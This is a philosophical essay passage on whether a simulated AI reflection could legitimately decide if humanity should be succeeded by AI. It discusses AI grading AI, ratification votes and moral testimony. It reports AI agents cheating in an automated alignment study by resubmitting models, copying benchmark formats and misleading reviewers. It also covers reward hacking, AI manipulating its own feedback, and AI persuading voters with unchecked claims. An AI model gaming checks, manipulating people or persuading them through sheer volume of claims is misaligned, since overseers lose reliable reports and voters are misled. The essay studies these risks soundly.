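Bentham's Bulldog, who argues for handing most major decisions to AI, proposes building trust in stages. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would improve the systems until they were better than most philosophers. These systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that.

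The plan relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Many philosophers who couldn't have written the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's books can see that he was very good. If this is true at every level of ability, each generation can choose a slightly better one to follow it.

The graders are supposed to reward skill rather than agreement, which is hard on a question like succession. If a system concludes that humanity should make way for AI, one grader might credit it with the courage to accept an unwelcome conclusion, while another might think it failed to understand what the argument left out. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, so higher standards could produce two excellent systems that still disagree.

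Small risks of error also add up. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound judgment to the next, and that judgment, once lost, is never recovered. After ten steps, the chance that judgment is still sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Assuming that errors never correct themselves is pessimistic but reasonable. A grader that wrongly rejects a type of argument will tend to choose successors that reject it too. Later generations might correct the error, but people could not easily tell a correction from a new mistake. No one knows the chance of success at each step, because measuring it would require an independent way to recognise sound judgment.

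Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of graders and trusting them where they agree. But lines that start from similar models may share mistakes, such as a bias toward the way models write, and all endorse a bad argument.

A commenter on Forethought's site questioned the starting assumption, asking why anyone should think that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they do it. In a Forethought podcast with Bentham's Bulldog, Fin Moorhouse doubted that having AI systems evaluate one another would work as well as the plan needs. Parfit's skill is also easier to recognise than a superhuman philosopher's would be, because his readers had decades to argue about his books and were about as intelligent as he was.

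### Shulman's plan

A second plan starts with questions people can check. Bentham's Bulldog credits it to Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, and considers it arguably the most promising approach. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning, or "epistemic constitutions". These rules could differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases relative to general principles, or to a theory's simplicity relative to how closely it fits the data.

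The developers would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then ask the best performers questions whose answers nobody can check, perhaps combining several systems' answers to limit the effect of any one system's peculiarities.

This is better than asking an AI to vouch for itself, because a system with bad judgment could fail the tests. People also take methods that work on questions they can check and use them on questions they can't. For example, they believe that stars still exist after leaving the observable universe. A commenter on Forethought's site pointed out that this confidence comes from well-supported physical theories, and argued that ethics also advances through experience of the world. If so, the plan might work better for ethics than its critics expect.

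But the tests may not reveal the differences that matter. Suppose systems A and B each answer 940 of 1,000 checkable questions correctly. A ignores an intuition unless a general principle supports it, while B keeps a strong intuition about a particular case even when no principle explains it. They give almost the same answers in mathematics and physics, where a proof or an experiment usually settles the question. But when asked whether humanity should be succeeded, A dismisses people's attachment to humanity and answers yes, while B gives weight to that attachment and answers no.

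The test gives no reason to prefer either system. People who thought A and B were equally likely to be right about succession before the test should still think so afterwards. Another million questions wouldn't help unless some of them depended on the rule that separates the two systems. Combining the systems wouldn't help either, because one answers yes and the other no, which makes a tie.

Even a difference in scores could mislead. If A got 950 questions right and B got 940, B might have lost points by relying on intuitions about particular cases, which are often wrong in physics. Many people expect heavy objects to fall faster than light ones, for example, even without air resistance. Such errors don't show that it's a mistake to care about humanity without a general principle to explain why.

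One suggestion in a discussion on Forethought's site was to add questions whose answers nobody can check but people are confident about. This would rule out a system that approved of pointless agony, but A and B would both pass. Only disputed questions would tell A and B apart, and someone would have to decide the correct answers to those before grading. A commenter thought people should also consider whether each system's rules are plausible in themselves. That is sensible, but it returns the decision to human philosophical judgment.

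### Can AI correct AI?

Part of the ladder already works when people have a good measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could improve other models' behaviour. The team included researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. They tested each method by training a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and an automatic check rejected methods that made it significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

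For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved, or (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). They combined these fractions using a geometric mean, so a method with no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods achieved 82% of the possible improvement on deception, 96% on reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a goal instead of doing what the user wants), and only 26% on agreeing with users' mistakes.

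For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of their methods used text that the model being trained had written. The improvement therefore required a reliable way to score the result, but not a better-behaved model to learn from.

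Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck.

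In an early experiment closer to the ladder, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, helped align a stronger one. It created training data for a version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of ability, so the result covers only one small step. The audit also measured only the ten problems Sonnet was trying to fix.

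Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model that confirmed the cheating, so the count may leave out cheating it failed to recognise.

None of this tests philosophical judgment. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research. An agent can reduce deception because a benchmark shows when a model has deceived someone, but there are no known correct answers about succession to check a model's conclusions against. An earlier Anthropic study similarly concluded that the main obstacle is now designing good measures of success.

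*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that the harder kind of research will contain undetected systematic errors, whether humans or AI systems do it. Because AI agents' errors tend to be correlated, people could become too confident that a system is safe even if no single result is wrong.

Carlsmith answers this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* by proposing that automated researchers improve the evaluation methods themselves. For the ladder, they could train some systems to reason badly, for example by ignoring any evidence that AI successors would mistreat humans, and mix these with sound systems for the graders to assess. The share of bad systems the graders approved would estimate q, the chance that a bad system passes, which people need to know to decide how much to trust the graders' approval. But the researchers could plant only flaws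 that people agree are flaws, so the experiment couldn't show whether an AI that sets aside attachment to humanity is reasoning badly.

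## What authority a faithful verdict would have

Suppose developers overcame all these difficulties and built a perfectly faithful simulated reflection. It starts from everyone alive, follows rules that both sides accepted beforehand, and shows that after a century of debate 70% of people would support succession and 30% would oppose it. No living person has taken part in the debate. People would still have to decide what to do with the result.

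### Four roles for a verdict

People could treat the verdict as a prediction of what a long reflection would conclude, as evidence about what is right, as advice, or as a binding decision. Faithfulness guarantees only that the prediction is correct, and a correct prediction has no authority by itself. For example, we can correctly predict that most people would sign anything under torture, but that doesn't show that what they sign is right. A century of reflection is presumably a better way to form an opinion, but someone has to argue for that, and the argument depends on whether the verdict is used as evidence, advice, or a binding decision.

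| Role | What people take a yes to mean | Further premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | People would support succession after reflecting under these rules | The result doesn't depend on chance, such as who speaks first |
| Evidence | Succession is probably right | This kind of reflection tends to find the right answer |
| Advice | Living people have reason to choose succession | What idealized people would choose also suits people as they are now |
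| Binding decision | Succession should go ahead even if living people object | Idealized people have a right to decide for living people |

A faithful verdict can be good evidence and still be bad advice for living people. A chess grandmaster may know that giving up the queen wins the game, but a beginner who copied the move wouldn't know how to continue. Similarly, simulated people might support succession because they would know how to supervise it, but living people would not know how.

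### If value is what idealized people would want

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and because that person would have certain attitudes toward it, such as desire or approval, after some idealization procedure. The "because" distinguishes this view from the belief that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes but idealized people always discover them, since in that case the truths would explain the attitudes.

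The view explains how people can be wrong about value even if there are no independent moral facts. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. If he found out, he would stop wanting this. People who left the future to successors that only seemed to have feelings would make the same mistake, and a faithful reflection could reveal it.

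If the view is right, a faithful verdict partly determines the right answer, rather than only being evidence of it. But each person's idealized attitudes settle only what is valuable relative to that person. In the example, succession would be good relative to 70% of people and bad relative to the other 30%, so the majority would need some further justification for overruling the minority.

Carlsmith also describes a circularity in defining what a person should do as whatever they would do with full information. Someone who already has full information can't use this definition to decide what to do, because it refers them back to their own decision. Simulated deliberators would have the same problem if they judged succession only by whether they would end up supporting it. They would have to consider something else, such as how happy the successors would be or what humans would lose.

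Deliberators can escape the circle by simply making a choice, which on this view will be correct. A version of the view that relies on desires may avoid the circle, since desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them. But at some point the deliberators may have to choose when there is no existing answer to find.

If simulated people can make such a choice, so can living ones. Carlsmith objects to passively treating one's idealized self as an authority to obey, and writes, "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." A friend of Carlsmith's was upset that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self and the procedure that created it.

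This seems right when living and idealized people have different values, but not when they differ in what they know. If Alfred refuses to hear that his puppy is a robot, he is only avoiding a fact.

Carlsmith prefers to treat idealized selves as advisers. He imagines a "ghost" of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a lot. If it could copy and enhance itself and build a civilization, he would readily defer to the ghosts at first, but he would trust them less as they became harder to understand.

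The designers could therefore report the simulated people's views at several stages. If most came to support succession in the second year, after learning that the successors could feel, living people would have good reason to listen. They would have much less reason if support appeared only after 90 years, when the simulated people could no longer explain their concepts to an outsider.

A commenter on the essay suggested idealizing a person in small steps, with each slightly improved version approving the next. The commenter expected this to help with urgent problems, such as extinction risk, but not for long afterward, because people would then have to decide which kinds of idealization were best.

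### Baker's argument against perfect deliberators

Some philosophers want the ideal deliberator to know everything, so that ignorance can't spoil the advice. The philosopher Derek Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that no such deliberator could exist. His argument has three premises:

1. If an agent is certain that she will do something, and this certainty comes from a source other than her own deliberation, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
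2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about some of her actions.
3. An agent who knows everything is already certain, from such sources, about everything she will do.

So nobody can be both perfectly rational and all-knowing. An example shows why the first premise is plausible. If an infallible oracle tells a woman that she will mow the lawn, she can't rationally give up this certainty, and she can't rationally decide not to mow while she has it, so she has no alternative left to consider.

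One reply is that the ideal agent could set aside what she knows about her future choices, just as a teacher can ignore students' taste in music when grading their essays because it has nothing to do with how good the essays are. But if the right choice is by definition whatever the ideal agent would choose, she has no independent standard for deciding which knowledge to ignore. Baker compares this to archery. It makes sense to allow for the wind when aiming at a bull's-eye, but not if the bull's-eye is defined as wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

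Another reply is to accept an almost perfect agent. Baker answers that such an agent could have slightly less knowledge, self-control or coherence, and that these three versions might give different advice. Without a way to compare such different failings, choosing one version as the authority would be arbitrary.

Baker argues against theories that explain every reason for action by what an ideal agent would do. He leaves open whether narrower theories, such as those about moral obligation, can be defended. His argument is a weak objection to using a simulated reflection as evidence or advice, because the simulated deliberators can know a great deal without knowing how they will vote. It is a stronger objection to the idea that their verdict has authority because it comes close to a perfect deliberator's. If there can be no perfect deliberator, the designers have to justify the limits they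 gave the simulated ones.

Living people could still deliberate after hearing a faithful verdict, because it predicts what they would conclude after a century of reflection, not what they will do next week. They would lose the freedom to deliberate only if an AI system were going to carry out the verdict whatever they decided.

### If moral facts don't depend on us

If moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, the verdict is a kind of expert testimony. Its value then depends on how reliable the simulated people are, because a perfect simulation of people who would get the answer wrong also gets it wrong.

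Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that succession is right, and that the simulated people answer such questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A yes would multiply the odds by four (0.8/0.2) and raise the probability to 31%. If the simulated people were right 95% of the time, a yes would raise it to 68%. Nobody knows how accurate they would be, because there is hardly any track record.

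Experts can also give their reasons. If an argument that living people can follow changed the simulated people's minds, living people can assess it for themselves. They need to rely on testimony only for the steps they can't follow, and those are the hardest to check.

Carlsmith once thought that people could follow their idealized selves without first settling which account of value is true. If there are independent moral truths and idealized selves always discover them, following those selves leads to the truths. If they sometimes fail, reflection was still the best anyone could do. If value is whatever they would want, they can't be wrong. He has since become less comfortable with this argument, partly because he doubts that "just do your idealization procedure" describes anything definite. The argument also supports reflecting for oneself more strongly than it supports obeying the result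 of someone else's reflection.

### Hypothetical and actual consent

Other people think a decision's legitimacy comes from the participation of those it affects. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to relying on an agreement among Rawls's imaginary people, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and no court should then make him sell it for $100.

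A supporter of simulated reflection could reply that the man would have agreed only out of ignorance, while simulated people know more than living ones. But suppose the man wrongly thinks his painting is valuable, and would gladly take $100 for it if he knew its real value. He has a good reason to sell, but the buyer still can't leave $100 and take the painting without his consent.

Hypothetical consent matters when nobody can ask the person concerned. If a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives often try to work out what she would have wanted, but if she wakes up, they ask her. A simulation might therefore have more authority to represent future generations than to represent living people, who can answer for themselves.

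*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues that whoever chooses a single goal for all AI systems is in effect choosing humanity's future. If humanity should make that choice, it must set the goal itself, and any other goal risks suppressing its ability to pursue the future it wants. But the paper also describes the right goal as the futures humanity *would* choose if it had the power. A faithful simulation could identify those futures without actually letting humanity choose.

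A related claim is that a society's values have to come from the people who live by them. On this view, people work out how to live together by arguing and negotiating, and they accept the result because they made it. Values imposed from outside could leave people alienated from their own society, even if they would eventually have reached the same values themselves. People could still agree to defer to an AI system on some questions, as they defer to courts or scientists. Succession complicates this view because most of those who lived by the result would be AI systems. If those who live by a set of values should help to make them, the successors may need a part in the decision too.

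In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the view that society has one deep and perhaps hidden goal that everyone's better self would endorse. They argue that societies hold together because courts, legislatures and shared norms let people live with disagreements that no argument will resolve. People can accept a decision they dislike if they regard the system as legitimate. Trying to align everyone with one goal may mean that one group imposes its values on the others.

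Much of the same team took this further about five months later in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). They doubt what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They compare it to the parallel axiom in geometry, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent system. They also point out that many real disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate.

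A perfectly faithful simulation would help to test this. Leibo and colleagues say that people should study convergence empirically, and if 99% of simulated people ended up on the same side, their doubts would look much weaker. Their political objection would remain, because people who would agree after a century still disagree now. Their own approach also has limits. They accept that coercion and habit can also keep a society stable, so an arrangement that works may not be one that people have good reason to accept. Finding a way for groups to live together is also hard if the proposal is for one of them to disappear.

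### Legitimate deliberation

Actual participation isn't enough if an AI system can manipulate the participants. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes an alternative to, or variation on, coherent extrapolated volition that tries to address this. He starts by defining endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's judgment about a claim if she expects to adopt his probability once she learns what it is, or P(claim | Bob's probability is p) = p, where P is Alice's probability. People don't endorse every later version of themselves. For example, someone wouldn't trust their drunk self to sign a contract, or their memory a year from now of what they had for lunch yesterday.

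An AI that maximised endorsement would probably exploit mistakes in what people endorse. Demski therefore wants AI systems to aim for legitimacy, meaning the kind of reasoning that people *should* endorse. He imagines an AI that trusts all its future feedback. If it knew that people on Wednesday would say it should have shut down on Tuesday, it would shut down on Tuesday. He compares this to a phone call from the future, which is close to what supporters of simulated reflection want. But the AI might manipulate people into approving of what it had done, including the manipulation. It would have to learn to disregard feedback it had obtained by manipulating people or taking over the feedback process.

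Demski's long list of possible signs of legitimacy includes valid reasoning, credible assumptions, no motive to reach a particular conclusion, and agreement between independent arguments. For group decisions, it also includes a democratic process. Another sign is that many of the relevant people had a chance to object and didn't. A faithful simulation could show the signs of good reasoning. Simulated people would also have had a century to object, but a living person who never heard about the debate would have had no chance to.

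A commenter replied that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead to mutually unacceptable results. For example, supporters and opponents of succession might disagree about whether a process that excludes AI systems can be legitimate. Demski expects legitimacy to be complicated and wants people and AI systems to keep improving their understanding of it together.

Another approach is to limit what a verdict can justify. *Position* (2026) objects that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down", because its only test of a right answer is what humanity would want. It proposes basic requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that not even idealized wishes can override. If idealized humanity approved of a well-meant deception, an AI bound by these requirements still wouldn't deceive anyone. A verdict in favor of succession therefore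 couldn't justify tricking living people into it.

*Position* defends these requirements by arguing that almost no set of goals can succeed without them. It concedes that this argument doesn't guarantee honesty in every case. The ban on deception therefore needs a further premise, for example that people have a right to the truth even if wiser versions of them would give it up.

### Refusing what a wiser self would accept

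Anyone who refuses a faithful verdict also needs a reason. Suppose a perfectly faithful simulation shows that a wiser version of a person, who knows everything she knows and has considered her objections, still supports succession. The person can't say that the simulation got her wrong. If she says that she doesn't agree yet, she is only restating how she differs from the wiser version.

She might have a better reason, such as thinking that the procedure replaced her values when it should only have informed them. She could also accept that a future full of AI successors would be better but deny that anyone may impose it on people who object, just as a patient can believe that her surgeon knows best and still refuse an operation.

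The patient is mostly deciding for herself, though, while people who refuse succession may block a future that others have good reason to want. Their right to refuse seems strongest when they would lose their own lives, homes or political rights. It is much weaker if AI systems would only settle distant galaxies.

People need a reason to ignore a faithful verdict as evidence or advice, but they may not need one to deny that it binds them, since they never gave it that authority. The designers could also ask the simulated people whether their verdict should bind living people. If most said no, anyone who enforced the verdict on succession in their name would be ignoring their other answer. If most said yes, that would be weaker evidence about the verdict's authority, because people who are sure they are right often want others to follow them.

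### Whether irreversibility raises the standard

People should be surer of a verdict before acting on it if the action would be permanent, even though permanence doesn't make the verdict less likely to be true. Suppose that going ahead with succession would lose the whole value of the future if succession is wrong. If it is right, waiting 10,000 years would lose about one part in 100,000 of that value, as MacAskill estimated for a long reflection. Suppose also that waiting has only a 1% chance of revealing a mistake. If p is the probability that succession is right, the expected gain from waiting is 0.01(1 − p) and the expected loss is 0.00001p. Going ahead is better only if p is above 99.9%, far higher than the 68% in the earlier example.

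This assumes that people can wait safely. If waiting carried a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy both possible futures, the threshold would fall to about 50%. The case for a very high standard therefore depends on solving the problem that made a long reflection look dangerous, which is the risk of catastrophe during the wait.

Irreversibility also matters to anyone who thinks legitimacy comes from consent. Voters can put up with a government they barely chose because they can remove it later, but they may have no way to withdraw their consent to succession.

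### Whether yes and no need the same standard

If a simulation is equally reliable in both directions, its yes and its no deserve equal trust. Someone who trusts it only when it opposes succession is judging it by whether they like the answer. People may still end up surer after one answer than the other because of what they believed before. If the simulated people are right 80% of the time, someone who began 10% confident that humanity should be succeeded would end up about 31% confident after a yes and 3% after a no.

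As decisions, the two answers need different standards only if they differ in how permanent they are and whose consent they override. People can accept "not yet" on fairly weak authority because they can ask again. But if a world government used AI to stop anyone from ever building a successor, the ban might be as hard to undo as succession, and it should meet the same standard. A trial in which AI systems governed a city of volunteers for twenty years, with a reliable way to end it, would need much less authority than either.

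A verdict of "not yet" can also become permanent if people keep repeating it. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, each delay would keep them out of power without their consent. A long series of postponements might then need as much authority as a permanent ban, even though each one seemed to need very little.

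## Putting the verdict to living people

Suppose the simulated reflection supports succession by 70 to 30, and the designers ask everyone alive to accept or reject that verdict. Voters may have spent an evening on a question that the simulated people debated for a century. If voters can only accept the verdict, the vote is meaningless. If they can refuse for any reason, they might reject it because they dislike the company that built the simulation, and the simulated reflection would have achieved nothing.

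Voters could have an unlimited right to refuse the verdict without making the reflection pointless. In the United States, a jury can acquit a defendant for any reason and prosecutors can't appeal, but evidence still decides most trials because jurors listen to it. The reflection would likewise matter if its arguments changed what voters thought. Much would then depend on how people hear the arguments and whether they agree because they understand them.

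### What each kind of vote can establish

| Form of ratification | What a yes can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referendum | More voters accept succession than reject it on that day | Whether they know the arguments |
| Citizens' assembly | A cross-section of people accept it after studying the case | Whether everyone else would |
| Staged consent with waiting periods | Support lasts, and survives some experience of AI systems in power | Whether people could still afford to refuse at the later stages |
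| Separate consent by communities | No community has overruled another | Whether minorities inside each community agree |

People who study a question can end up with views far from those of people who don't. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems and backed a new one by 146 to 7. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters agreed, just short of the 60% needed for the change. The voters hadn't been through whatever convinced the assembly, and people voting on succession wouldn't have been through the reflection that led to the verdict.

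Even the members of an assembly can't each read the full arguments. A simulated century would produce 1.35 billion words, which would take one person about 60 years to read at 250 words a minute, six hours a day, 250 days a year. But if software summarised the transcript in layers, an assembly of 150 people could divide the 1,800 first-round summaries among themselves, which would take each member about six hours to read. Everyone could then read all 18 second-round summaries in another nine hours and notice if the second round had dropped an objection.

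Staged consent would begin with steps that people can undo, such as letting AI systems govern a few cities, and would require new approval before each larger step. Supporters would lose the advantage of being able to keep asking until they win. If succession needs three approvals, each vote has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, and the errors are independent, the chance of three wrong approvals is one in 8,000. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the same AI might have persuaded the same people each time. Refusing also gets harder as AI systems take over more institutions, so the last vote could be a formality.

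Separate consent protects groups that a global majority would outvote, but it makes agreement very unlikely if every group has a veto. If 200 communities each had a 95% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree about once in 28,500 attempts. Each community could instead decide only for itself. That works as long as a human community can defend its choice against much more capable neighbours, which no vote can guarantee.

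### Accepting a conclusion without understanding it

Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever adopt a moral belief on someone else's word. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses "pure moral testimony", a moral claim made without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Most of us would trust a friend on whether animals can suffer, but we tend to think we should make up our own minds about whether eating them is wrong. Similarly, people might believe a simulation's finding that AI successors would be happy, but hesitate to support succession on the simulated people's word alone.

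Hills thinks that what they would lack is moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Suppose that succession is right because the successors would be very happy and no living person would lose anything. Someone who understands this can:

- follow another person's explanation of why these facts support succession;
- explain it in their own words;
- reach the verdict when given only the facts;
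- supply the right reason when given only the verdict;
- do the same for a similar case, such as successors who would be happy but would make living people poorer.

People can understand why succession is right only if it is right. But someone who accepted a mistaken verdict could learn the arguments for it well enough to pass the same test as someone who understood a correct one. Passing would therefore show that voters had grasped the case for succession, but not that the case was sound.

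Deference is less than ideal on this account, but it isn't always wrong. Someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who can, and someone with poor moral judgment may do better to follow a good adviser. Hills borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, a man who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he can't see why. A supporter of succession might say that most humans are like Peter when it comes to machine minds, but opponents would reply that Peter already knew he was bad at recognising sexism.

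The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony can give people knowledge but not understanding, but denies that they would do better to ignore moral testimony they know to be reliable. Whether anyone could know that a simulation is reliable is a separate question. Hills describes Paulina Sliwa's argument that nothing is wrong with moral testimony in general. Sliwa thinks relying on it seems odd in some cases only because the question is so disputed that nobody can reasonably expect to find a reliable adviser. Her defence therefore gives little support for trusting a verdict on succession, which is at least as controversial as eating meat.

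In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert ask McGrath, a Princeton philosopher, about a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife says it is immoral. McGrath agrees that this seems strange, though it wouldn't seem strange for him to turn left because his wife has a better sense of direction. She still thinks that deferring to others about morality is no worse in principle than deferring to them about physics. The difficulty is in identifying the experts. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, but people have to use their own moral judgment to choose between two moral experts. As the hosts point out, someone with no sense of direction can still identify a good navigator, while someone with bad moral judgment will probably choose an adviser who shares it.

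McGrath allows that experts would be easier to identify if moral theorists all came to agree. Near-unanimity in a simulation might likewise be some evidence of expertise, but a 70 to 30 split would be much weaker evidence. She also mentions Montaigne's advice to ask a passing stranger about a quarrel, because a personal stake distorts judgment. There is no such stranger for succession, since humans and AI systems both have something to gain or lose.

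*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. People who had really reflected for a century would be better placed, so deferring to their verdict should seem less suspicious. The case for accepting it would be stronger if living people could question the simulated ones. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. For example, a farmer could tell his delegate that its argument leaves out what he owes his ancestors, and keep pressing until the reply made sense to him or he concluded that the delegate had no answer.

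Explanation may not be enough, though. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If that is right, staged consent has an advantage, because people would have lived under AI government before the last vote.

### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Some people follow an AI's moral advice even when it gives no reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced participants' judgments whether or not it came with an argument. Announcing the verdict on succession without reasons might therefore win votes, whatever philosophers think of accepting moral claims on testimony alone.

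*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments on whether people adopt the moral principles of a model they talk to. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. Participants judged 20 dilemmas, each about a harmful act. In half of them, the act would produce more good overall.

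Comparing the two sets separates concern for outcomes from refusal to cause harm. If someone rejects a share c of the harmful acts that bring no greater benefit and a share i of those that do, the standard formulas give an outcome score of U = c − i and a rule score of D = i / (1 − U). A person who rejects nine of the ten acts without a greater benefit and five of the ten with one has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83.

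In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the two models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all alone once more. These are the average scores, in standardised units:

| Model and score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based model, rule score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
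| Rule-based model, outcome score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based model, rule score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based model, outcome score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. A difference of 0.90 would put the average person in one group above about 82% of the people in the other. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

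Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had absorbed the models' arguments and weren't just going along with them. But participants were answering the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may simply have remembered their answers. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that the shift toward outcomes lasts better than the shift toward rules, because only the rule score fell significantly. But the two scores fell by similar amounts, 0.16 and 0.23, so the difference in how well the shifts last may not be real.

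The second experiment had 274 American participants, including a control group that talked to no model. Compared with the controls, people who talked to the rule-based model had rule scores 0.77 standard deviations higher, and those who talked to the outcome-based model had outcome scores 0.67 higher. Participants then rated 11 policies that the models had not been set up to discuss, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in rule scores made people less willing to vote for all 11, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the outcome-based model. The estimate is less secure than the comparison with the controls because it assumes that nothing else explains the link between people's rule scores and their votes. If it is right, an AI that emphasised moral rules could turn voters against succession without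 mentioning it, because succession would be a drastic new policy.

An AI that tries to persuade people has a larger advantage than most would expect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford that has since been revised. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human.

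AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words at a time, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate claims persuaded people about as well as inaccurate ones. People could barely tell when a partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). An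 AI could therefore win support for succession by making more claims than voters had time to assess.

Most of the effect disappeared with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

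Results on behaviour are mixed. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that donations were no different after advice from an AI, advice from a human or no advice at all, even though participants considered the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The most likely reason is that Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise money, while Maier and colleagues studied advisers. The instructions designers give an AI for explaining the verdict could therefore matter more than which AI they use.

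### Persuaded or unmoved

People may accept a well-explained verdict only because the AI is persuasive, and may ignore a badly explained one. In the case for handoff, Bentham's Bulldog expects them to ignore the verdict however well it is explained, because people rarely take expert testimony seriously on questions that aren't factual. Myers and Everett, cited by Lyu and colleagues, found that people expect AI moral advisers to be more utilitarian than humans and distrust utilitarian ones. People would therefore expect an AI to conclude that succession would maximise welfare, and would distrust that conclusion.

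Wei Dai is more pessimistic about the voters. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists flaws that humanity should fix before it builds extremely powerful technology, including being easy to manipulate with plausible-sounding philosophical arguments and not realising how bad we are at philosophy. On this view, a yes from living people shows very little, however well the designers run the vote. Dai hopes that humanity has slowly corrected itself in the past and may continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop it. Ord replied that he sees this as part of a long reflection.

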